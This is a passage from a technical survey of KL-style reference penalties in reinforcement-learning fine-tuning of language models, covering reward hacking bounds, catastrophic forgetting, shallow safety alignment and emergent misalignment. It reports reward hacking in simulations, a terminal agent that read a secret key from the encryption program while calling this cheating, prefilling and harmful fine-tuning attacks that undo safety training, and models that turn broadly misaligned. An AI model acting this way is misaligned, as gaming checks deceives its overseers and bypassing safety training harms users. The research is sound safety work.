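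### Penalties on the states an agent visits

For an agent, it also matters where its actions lead. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore measure χ² between the distributions of situations and actions that the policy and the reference policy encounter. These are called occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation of c when the reference policy acts, and they say that reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove

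true gain ≥ (1/c)·[ proxy gain − √( (1 − c²)·χ² ) ]

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.7, the true gain must be at least 0.27. If χ² exceeds 2.8, the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any true gain. A policy whose lower bound on true gain is positive cannot be hacking the reward, but Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where a better policy exists and the bound is never positive. Developers also rarely know the correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and objective.

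Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no f-divergence between action distributions, averaged over time, can give this kind of guarantee. Small differences in action can add up and lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step drove glucose far outside the healthy range. Averaging over steps hides this accumulation, much as per-token KL did in the Mixtral experiment.

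An agent's occupancy measure has no simple formula, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish situations the policy encounters from those the reference policy encounters, and estimated the divergence from that network's output. The table shows the median true reward in four simulations (higher is better). The penalties use the coefficient that gave the best true reward.

| Simulation | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, situations and actions | χ², situations and actions |
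|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy hacked its reward. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps to keep the highway clear. In the glucose simulation, nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty on visited situations, and replacing KL with χ² added little. The choice of divergence mattered most in tomato watering, a small grid world. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on situations alone gave the best result (−10.24).

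For a chatbot that gives one reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because its actions determine the whole text. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared only KL and χ² in their language-model experiment, which used a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and a policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. Policies trained with the KL and χ² penalties scored 16.81 and 16.94. The difference between those two scores was smaller than the variation between KL runs with different random seeds.

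## KL divergence, forgetting and unintended changes

Fine-tuning a model for one task can damage unrelated abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. InstructGPT's early loss of accuracy on reading comprehension is an example. If distance from the starting model predicted this damage, a developer could track one number during training instead of testing every ability.

### KL divergence as a predictor

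In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They used SFT and GRPO without a reference penalty (a similar method for the robot), and repeated the training with many settings. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

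Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task while scores on the older tasks hardly changed, whereas the gains from SFT came with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL, D(π_ref||π), averaged over prompts from the new task, where π_ref is the model before fine-tuning. They established this mainly with a small image classifier, because they could train it hundreds of times. The classifier first learned to recognise clothing and to label digits by parity. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained it further on only the digits and measured how much its accuracy on clothing fell.

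| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

In the language models, forward KL explained less of the variation (R² = 0.71). In the classifier, it did only slightly better than reverse KL, so the result supports KL divergence in general more than it supports forward KL in particular.

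A correlation like this could arise without KL causing any forgetting, since a higher learning rate or longer training can increase both. A stronger test changes the target of training. Suppose any even digit counts as a correct label for an image of a 4, and the initial classifier gives each even digit 12% and each odd digit 8%. A new classifier that gives 99% to the even digits has a forward KL of 1.2 nats if it divides that 99% equally among them, but 3.1 nats if it gives 98% to the digit 0. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the initial classifier's predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between accuracy on the new task and forgetting.

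These tests suggest that the distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm used to train it. The tests do not fully isolate KL, because new labels also change the gradients. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet explain how a large KL on the new task harms performance on older tasks.

### The role of on-policy data

To find out why reinforcement learning moved the model less, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a simpler method train on the model's own responses, while SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO, train on responses from other models. GRPO and SimPO also make wrong responses less likely, whereas the simpler method trains only on correct ones. The two methods that used the model's own responses reached the same accuracy as the other two with a much smaller KL and less forgetting, so learning from wrong answers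 does not explain the difference.

The researchers also prove that, with rewards of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the fully accurate policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. The proof assumes a simpler family of policies than neural networks provide and a nearly exact fit at each step. Ordinary gradient steps can miss this policy, but in the earlier example where training raised the ratio of two correct answers from 1.5:1 to 12:1, the final reverse KL was only 2.5 nats, compared with a minimum of 2.2 at the same accuracy. A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore lose much of its variety and still stay fairly close to the starting model. Fitting demonstrations can require much larger changes if they contain answers the starting model would almost never have given.

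Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also credit on-policy data with reducing forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks (instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle), then tested them on the other two and on mathematics and safety. The SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the training task and the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

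| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

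The GRPO runs had a reference penalty with β = 0.05, but removing it made little difference to forgetting except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty. In these experiments, it was therefore mainly sampling from the current policy, rather than the penalty, that limited forgetting.

One result from Chen and colleagues seems to conflict with the classifier experiment. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned general knowledge through SFT on correct answers written by the initial model, its average score on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. These answers are samples from the filtered distribution, which should be an ideal target because it is the closest fully accurate policy to the initial model. The scores probably fell because the dataset held at most five answers per prompt, and a model that trains on them twice can memorise them instead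 of learning the distribution. The KL measurements fit this explanation, since the forward KL was 39 after this training and 4 after GRPO. In tests on two Qwen models, generating new answers at the start of each pass over the prompts removed most of the forgetting.

### Why mode-seeking training can preserve old abilities

Chen and colleagues use a simulation to explain the finding that SFT causes more forgetting than penalised reinforcement learning. In the simulation, one peak of a distribution stands for old knowledge and another for the new task. The usual contrast between mass-covering and mode-seeking would suggest the opposite result, because SFT minimises a forward KL, which is mass-covering, and penalised reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL, which is mode-seeking.

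When the policy was a single bell curve, forward KL caused less forgetting than reverse KL, as is usually expected. At the same gain on the new task, overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the policy had two peaks, reverse KL moved one to the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while forward KL reduced overlap with the old peak by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-peak case because they already have many modes. Even with two peaks, reverse KL caused forgetting if the second peak started too far from the new task.

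However, the simulation varies the training data as well as the direction of the KL divergence. The forward-KL runs drew samples only from the new peak, so their loss did not penalise the policy for dropping the old one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that in a similar two-peak model, SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old peak to zero, even if the model already represents that peak perfectly. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does better partly because its target includes the old behaviour. Mixing old examples into the SFT data can prevent the collapse.

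The simulation also has no prompts. In a language model, old abilities mostly involve prompts outside the new task, and training damages these abilities through shared parameters. The two-peak picture is a useful analogy for this damage but does not model it directly.

### Evidence against a simple law

Chen and colleagues tested the proposed link between KL and forgetting on their own models, estimating the forward KL from 100 examples per task. Across models, methods and tasks, KL had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, accounting for 27% of the variation. GRPO always had the smallest KL and the least forgetting, but the two kinds of SFT did not follow this pattern. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned arithmetic, SFT on the model's own answers gave a KL of 896 and 19.5 points of forgetting, while SFT on the larger model's answers gave a smaller KL (847) but more forgetting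 (29.5 points).

Comparisons of KL between tasks are even less reliable. The small Llama model forgot nothing after GRPO on arithmetic, where its KL was 71, but forgot a great deal after SFT on its own general-knowledge answers, where its KL was 39. A KL threshold that works for one task may therefore be useless for another.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found an exception in which the model with the larger KL divergence forgot less. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions by SFT and then continued with reinforcement learning. The final model had a larger forward KL from the original than the SFT model did, but it performed better on earlier tasks. They also identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model used for the science questions. The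 final model still used about 68% of these heads, while the SFT model used 52%.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the earlier tasks, whereas *RL's Razor* measured it on the new one, so their study is not an exact replication. But if a small change in outputs protected old abilities, the connection should be especially clear on the earlier tasks. Changes in wording may explain the result, because they can produce a large KL without making an answer wrong. The study covers only one model, and preserved attention heads could be a sign of retention without being its cause.

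Reinforcement learning can also preserve a skill when the rules of a task change. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO. In one task, they trained the model to follow directions through a city using compass points, then tested it with "left" and "right". In the text-only version, the initial model chose the correct action in 80.8% of steps. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, while further SFT instead lowered it to 1.3%. When the model had to recognise landmarks in street images, its initial score was 35.7%, compared with 45.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after further SFT.

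The differences were smaller in a card game where the model had to reach 24 using the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings were worth 10 in training but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the text version, success on the test rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with SFT.

Chu and colleagues did not measure KL, so their results are consistent with the KL account but do not test it. The fall to 1.3% may also exaggerate the damage, because a model that keeps answering with compass points scores zero even if it can still work out the route. Reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rules after excessive SFT, and in the text version of the card game it failed without initial SFT because the model did not follow instructions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data and proposes filtering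 SFT data to narrow the gap.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

KL divergence can also show where in a response fine-tuning has changed a model's predictions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, with their pretrained versions. It measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token distributions at each position in harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for the rest.

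The first few tokens of a response are enough to make a model look safe. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore make a model pass ordinary tests by making such openings likely, while hardly changing how the model behaves after a harmful opening.

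If the reward also favoured refusals after a harmful opening, the tilted distribution with a small β would not have this weakness. Training does not reach this optimum because a policy that has learned to refuse immediately almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no reward signal for what follows one. The reverse KL from the pretrained model also gives these openings almost no weight.

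Attackers can write the start of the model's answer themselves. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues reduced this to 2.8% by training the model on ordinary instructions and 256 examples in which a refusal often followed up to 100 tokens of harmful text. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) achieved a similar effect with a staged form of DPO, which on average suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as much as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100.

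Fine-tuning can also undo the early change quickly. After six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples, the Llama model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its distribution changed most at the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that protects those positions:

loss = −Σ_t (2/β_t) · ln σ( β_t · ln( π(y_t|h_t) / π_ref(y_t|h_t) ) )

Here π_ref is the chat model before fine-tuning. The gradient is that of SFT with each token multiplied by a weight

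w_t = 2 / (1 + ρ_t^β_t), where ρ_t = π(y_t|h_t)/π_ref(y_t|h_t)

At the start of fine-tuning, ρ_t is 1 and every weight is 1, as in ordinary SFT. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was under the chat model, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that. The loss slows changes to the opening but leaves the rest of the response relatively free to change. They also derive the loss from reinforcement learning with a separate KL coefficient for each position.

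| Fine-tuning data for the Llama chat model | Harmful answers, SFT (%) | Harmful answers, new loss (%) | Task score, SFT | Task score, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | | |
| Examples of unconditional obedience | 79.5 | 8.1 | | |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

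Performance fell most in mathematics, where the Llama model lost 4.3 points, though the Gemma model lost none. This defence suits companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, but someone who has the weights can avoid it by using ordinary SFT.

### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may recommend self-harm in reply to an everyday question. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to prevent this during fine-tuning. One is to add 0.1 times the KL divergence between the tuned and original models, computed on the training examples, to the training loss.

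The researchers trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on harmful legal, medical or security advice. They used a language model to judge the answers to 24 general questions and to questions from the training domain. A good defence should lower misalignment on the general questions but still let the model learn what the training data teaches, since a defence that blocks all learning would be useless to customers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-parameter model. "Mixed data" means the training set included 5% extra examples of good behaviour.

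| Training data | General: no defence | General: KL | General: mixed data | Same domain: no defence | Same domain: KL | Same domain: mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty removed about nine tenths of the general misalignment, but also between 31% and 62% of the narrow behaviour. Mixed data avoided this loss. For the mixed data, Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and excluded refusals. Mixed data had a less clear advantage in the larger model, where it left more general misalignment than the KL penalty did on code, medical and security data.

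The penalty's effect on harmless tasks varied widely. In one set of algebra problems, the researchers swapped the meanings of symbols such as plus and minus. Ordinary SFT reached 30% to 38% on the three swapped versions, while the model trained with the KL penalty scored at most 1%, no better than before training. On questions in Faroese, which the model could not answer at first, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In a test of GRPO on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with β = 0.1, but fell to 61.3% with β = 1.

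The complete failure on swapped symbols is surprising given how small the coefficient is. If the original model gave the new answer once in a million attempts, the loss in the published formula would be lowest when the tuned model gave that answer about 70% of the time under reverse KL, or 90% under forward KL. Either the code scales the penalty differently from the formula or training stopped far from the optimum, so the result is weak evidence that KL penalties in general prevent this kind of learning.

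*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a more gradual trade-off. SFT on a malicious model's responses led to 29.6% misaligned answers. With a KL coefficient of 1, this rate fell to 20.1% and task accuracy fell by 3.5 points. With a coefficient of 5, the rate fell to 3.6% and accuracy fell by 12.3 points. Penalizing change along one internal direction associated with the trait lowered the rate to 6.5% without reducing accuracy, though results varied considerably between runs. Unlike a KL penalty, this method requires the developer to know which trait to look for.

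All these rates depend on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but that this was largely an effect of response length. When the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

### Which prompts the penalty covers

A KL penalty computed on medical questions does not measure changes in the model's answers to other questions. In principle, a model could answer every medical question as before, with zero KL on those questions, and answer every other question with an insult. Shared parameters make this unlikely, which is probably why KL on a new task can predict forgetting elsewhere. But a small average KL on the training prompts does not guarantee small changes on others. The penalty also restrains the model on the medical questions, where the developer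 wants it to change.

In the forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary training, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They then added a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, computed on questions and answers from other fields, such as finance. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The answers in the penalty data included both good and bad advice, so the penalty also limited changes in how the model continues a bad answer.

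Adding good advice from other fields to the training data worked less well. The model still became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up one sixth of the data. To eliminate general misalignment, the researchers had to reduce that share to one twelfth, and the model then gave bad advice on fewer than 5% of medical questions. Kaczér and colleagues had more success with added data, perhaps because they selected it to counteract misalignment.

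Soligo and colleagues also asked why ordinary training spreads the misbehaviour. The generally misaligned model had about twice the KL from the original, even on medical questions, but it fitted the training data better with a smaller change in its weights. SFT can therefore arrive at a solution that is further away in KL because it is easier to reach by changing the weights. The narrow solution was also less stable. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data, the model became generally misaligned again.

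A penalty that is too weak can hide the problem instead of preventing it. Some models trained with a smaller coefficient gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but started giving them once the researchers scaled up fine-tuning's changes to the weights. To choose the prompts, the developer also has to guess which fields the damage might reach.

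## Moving, weakening or removing the reference model

Many 2025 and 2026 recipes for training reasoning models and agents have no reference penalty. Others keep a very small one, or replace the reference model as training proceeds.

### Why developers drop the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues used the reference penalty partly to keep the policy close to text that the reward model could score accurately. When a program instead scores answers by comparing them with a known solution, the scores stay accurate however far the policy moves, so the penalty is largely unnecessary for this purpose. Lambert accordingly describes such verifiable rewards as much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

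The penalty can also hold back useful changes. A model that learns to reason at length and correct its own mistakes writes text that the reference model would seldom write. If a 10,000-token solution diverges by 0.01 nats per token, the total is 100 nats. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives β = 0.04 as a common value with verifiable rewards. At that value the penalty is 4, while the reward for a correct answer is typically only 1. Lowering β to 0.001 reduces the penalty to 0.1.

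Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained small models on mathematics and found that lower values of β gave higher accuracy and more stable training. However, their reference was a sharpened version of the starting model, which gives extra probability to responses that were already likely. Training towards that distribution without a task reward was unstable, so a small β may have helped partly because it kept the model less close to a poor target.

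The third reason is that the reference model requires extra memory and compute. A frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB of memory at 16-bit precision, and it has to process every response the policy generates.

Without the penalty, the policy does not necessarily keep moving away from the starting model. Lambert shows the logs of a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β = 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward rose, while the KL divergence from the starting model increased at first and then fluctuated.

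### What the penalty can still protect

Programs that check a model's work can also be wrong. For *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) built about 14,600 tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal, each with a program that tests the result. When they later asked GPT-5.6 Sol to review the tasks, it judged that 76% had tests an agent could pass without finishing the work. In another 11%, the agent could find the answer or the tests in its files. The researchers repaired most of these tasks and discarded the rest.

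The trained model also took shortcuts on a benchmark. In a code-breaking task, it read the secret key from the encryption program. Its reasoning described this as cheating, but it submitted the solution anyway and received no credit. A reference penalty discourages such shortcuts only if the reference model seldom takes them.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that removing the penalty can also lead to forgetting, though Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting in their GRPO runs, which had no penalty. The TMax model, also trained without a penalty, improved from 73.3% to 91.1% on AIME problems and from 44.0% to 53.5% on a benchmark of software bugs. It used a terminal in both tests, so the results are little evidence of how training affected skills such as conversation.

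The evidence on variety and stability is mixed. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, compared ways to stop a model's entropy from collapsing. Under GRPO with no penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training. A penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced the fall, but so did a higher upper clipping limit and an adaptive entropy bonus. The penalty's effect is surprising, since a divergence of 100 nats would lower the reward by only 0.01. It possibly worked because NVIDIA's loss contains the k3 estimator, whose gradient does not fade as a token's probability approaches zero.

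*EMA Policy Gradient* reports that a small positive β was needed to prevent collapse when training updated all of a model's parameters. Shah and colleagues found the same for training on stale samples.

### Recipes without a reference penalty still limit each update

"No KL" usually means no reference penalty. These recipes still limit how far the policy may move from the sampling policy.

DeepSeek kept a reference penalty. For a 32-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using β = 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 205,000 responses. DAPO, a revision of GRPO from the same year, removed the penalty. According to NVIDIA's report, the argument for removing it is that models naturally diverge from their starting point when they learn long chains of reasoning. DAPO still clips the ratio between a token's probability under the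 current policy and under the sampling policy, but with a higher upper limit so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster.

According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed the reference penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference model. Both teams mask tokens whose probabilities have moved too far from their values at sampling. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), another recipe for terminal agents, sets the reference penalty to zero and uses PPO's clipping.

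| Recipe | Reference penalty | Limit relative to the sampling policy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B model) | β = 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps | GRPO's clipping |
| NVIDIA | β = 0.0001, occasional resets | clipping at 0.8 and 1.4 |
| DAPO | none | clipping with a higher upper limit |
| GLM-5 | none | GRPO with IcePop masking |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | none | masking outside a range of log-ratios |
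| TMax | none | DPPO masking, threshold 0.1 |
| *Terminal-RSI* | none | PPO's clipping |

Confusing the two constraints can make sources seem to disagree. *EMA Policy Gradient* cites Kimi as an example of large-scale training that still uses KL, whereas Lambert says Kimi has no KL penalty. Yao and colleagues describe a Kimi penalty on the ratio to the sampling policy, which may be the term *EMA Policy Gradient* refers to.

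TMax is the clearest case of a team trying the reference penalty and rejecting it. Ivison and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, and their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Three other changes helped: DPPO instead of GRPO, 32 attempts per task instead of 8, and 32-bit precision in the model's final layer, which reduced the mismatch between the training and inference engines. With no penalty (β = 0), the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 16.1% to 28.8%.

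Instability increased when an agent took more than ten turns, and it did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five turns. Lambert, who worked on TMax, attributes it to drift from the sampling policy. That would explain why the reference penalty was a poor remedy, since it penalises everything the policy has learned since the start of training, not just large departures from the policy that generated the samples.

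*CoTrace* (2026) uses TMax's training code but restores a reference penalty, with β = 0.01. The penalty is meant to stabilize updates, because each training stage uses only 2,304 attempts. *CoTrace* also changed the number of attempts per task and the age of the samples, so its results do not isolate the penalty's effect.

### Capable and weak starting models

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They treat planning as finding a route through a network of points. At each step, the model picks the next point based on its current position and its destination, and it receives a reward of 1 for a valid route.

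Without a penalty, the variety of valid routes provably tends to keep shrinking even after the model solves every training problem. In an experiment with a small transformer and 100 points, the model ended up with one route per problem, and its accuracy on new problems fell as the variety disappeared.

With a penalty, each possible next point k ends up with a probability of either zero or

π(k) ∝ π_ref(k)·exp( p(k)/β )

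where p(k) is the probability that a step to k belongs to a valid route. This is the tilted distribution applied to a single step. Since p(k) is at most 1, the exponential is at most e^(1/β), which is 148 at β = 0.2. Suppose only one next point is valid. If the starting model picks it 10% of the time, the trained policy picks it 94% of the time. If the starting model picks it 0.01% of the time, the trained policy still picks it only 1.5% of the time.

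A capable starting model can therefore keep its variety with only a modest loss of accuracy, but the same penalty can prevent a weak model from learning. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, stronger penalties also preserved more routes but lowered training accuracy.

NVIDIA's researchers make a similar distinction, saying that the case for removing the penalty is often based on pretrained models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas their own model could already write coherent reasoning. The theory predicts that the penalty will cause some loss of training reward even for a capable model, but the benefit should appear in the variety of solutions and in performance on new tasks. The TMax result is consistent with this, since the penalty lowered Qwen 3.5's reward even though the model had already been through extensive training.

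However, the formula cannot explain the effect of very small penalties. At β = 0.01 the exponential can reach e^100, and far more at lower values, so the optimal policy can adopt almost any valid step. If such penalties help, they must do so mainly by affecting training on the way to the optimum.

### Replacing the reference model

*Scaling Up RL* describes long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. The researchers found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss, which left little room for further learning. They addressed this with a hard reset, in which they copied the current policy into the reference model and cleared the optimizer's record of past gradients.

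Training took eight successive runs, with resets when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When the researchers extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, validation scores started to improve again. By the end, average scores had risen by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles, though part of the last gain came from learning the required answer format.

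These results do not show how much the new reference model contributed. Each reset also cleared the optimizer, and between runs the researchers sometimes added data, changed the reward or increased the number of responses per prompt.

A reset also gives up the limit on total drift. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) sets up a sequence of rounds in which each round's optimal policy becomes the next round's reference, with β unchanged. Every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after m rounds

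π_m(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp( m·r(x, y)/β )

This is the optimum for a single penalty of β/m against the original model. In the earlier example of three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, ten rounds at β = 1 give the best response 99.9% of the probability, just as one run at β = 0.1 would. No round moves the policy more than 0.18 nats from that round's reference, but the final policy is 4.6 nats from the original model.

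Accidental losses also become permanent. In the earlier example of two proofs, if training shifts the ratio from 60:40 to 90:10, a penalty based on the original reference would pull it back, but after a reset the penalty pulls it towards 90:10. The measured KL also drops to zero at a reset, although the policy has not changed. To track total drift, a developer has to keep the original model and occasionally measure the divergence from it.

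### A reference that follows the policy

*EMA Policy Gradient* moves the reference gradually. Its reference parameters are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters θ:

θ_ref ← η·θ_ref + (1 − η)·θ

The recommended η is 0.99, with one update every ten training steps, so the reference reflects roughly the last thousand steps. A moving reference takes as much memory as a fixed one because the system still stores a second model.

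The paper's analysis shows how this changes the penalty. Take a single parameter with Fisher information F, a learning rate α and a constant reward gradient g, and update the average at every step. For small differences, the gap between the policy and its reference settles at

θ − θ_ref = α·g / (1 − η + αβF)

With a fixed reference (η = 1), the policy stops moving when the gap reaches g/(βF), because the penalty then balances the reward. With η below 1, the reference keeps moving toward the policy, so the policy never stops. Its speed is (1 − η)/(1 − η + αβF) times its speed without a penalty, which is half if η = 0.99 and αβF = 0.01. A moving average therefore limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can go. The gap grows without limit if αβF exceeds 1 + η, so the penalty must not be too strong for the learning rate.

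The paper pairs the moving average with a better estimator of the KL divergence. For reverse KL, this top-k estimator computes the sum exactly over the k most probable tokens, usually 32, and estimates the rest from one extra token drawn from the remaining vocabulary. A correction term keeps the gradient unbiased. Reversing some of this correction also shifts probability towards less likely tokens, which acts as an entropy bonus.

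The table gives the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to answer questions with a search engine.

| Method | Accuracy on seven datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.2 |
| With moving-average reference | 34.8 |
| With moving average and top-k reverse KL | 36.4 |
| With moving average, top-k reverse KL and entropy bonus | 42.5 |
| With moving average and top-k forward KL | 42.3 |

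The moving reference contributed 3.6 of the roughly 11 points gained. Most of the rest depended on forward KL or the entropy bonus, which both keep the policy's choices more varied. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.8% with the new method and 50.3% with GRPO. With the new method, the model also solved more problems within sixteen attempts, so the gain did not reduce variety.

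### Weighting the penalty by the reference model's confidence

Another option is to keep the reference model fixed but relax the penalty where that model's predictions are least certain. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) tested this by using reinforcement learning to teach eight-digit addition to a small GPT-2 model that had already learned to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step.

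Most of the written steps were the same as before. The errors came from a few critical tokens, where the model had to copy an extra digit but tended to treat the number as shorter. A mistake at one of these tokens almost always led to a wrong answer. The starting model was noticeably less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty at each token by

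( 1 − H(π_ref(·|h)) / H_max )^c

where H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, H_max is the highest possible entropy and c sets how sharply the penalty falls with uncertainty. The weight is 1 when the reference model is certain and 0 when it considers all tokens equally likely. In the seven-digit model, the certainty at critical tokens was 0.13 lower than the average elsewhere. If that average is close to 1, an exponent of 10 cuts the penalty at critical tokens to about a quarter of its full strength.

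The model learned eight-digit addition much better with the weighted penalty than with the standard one, and the gain held over a wide range of exponents. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to its starting level.

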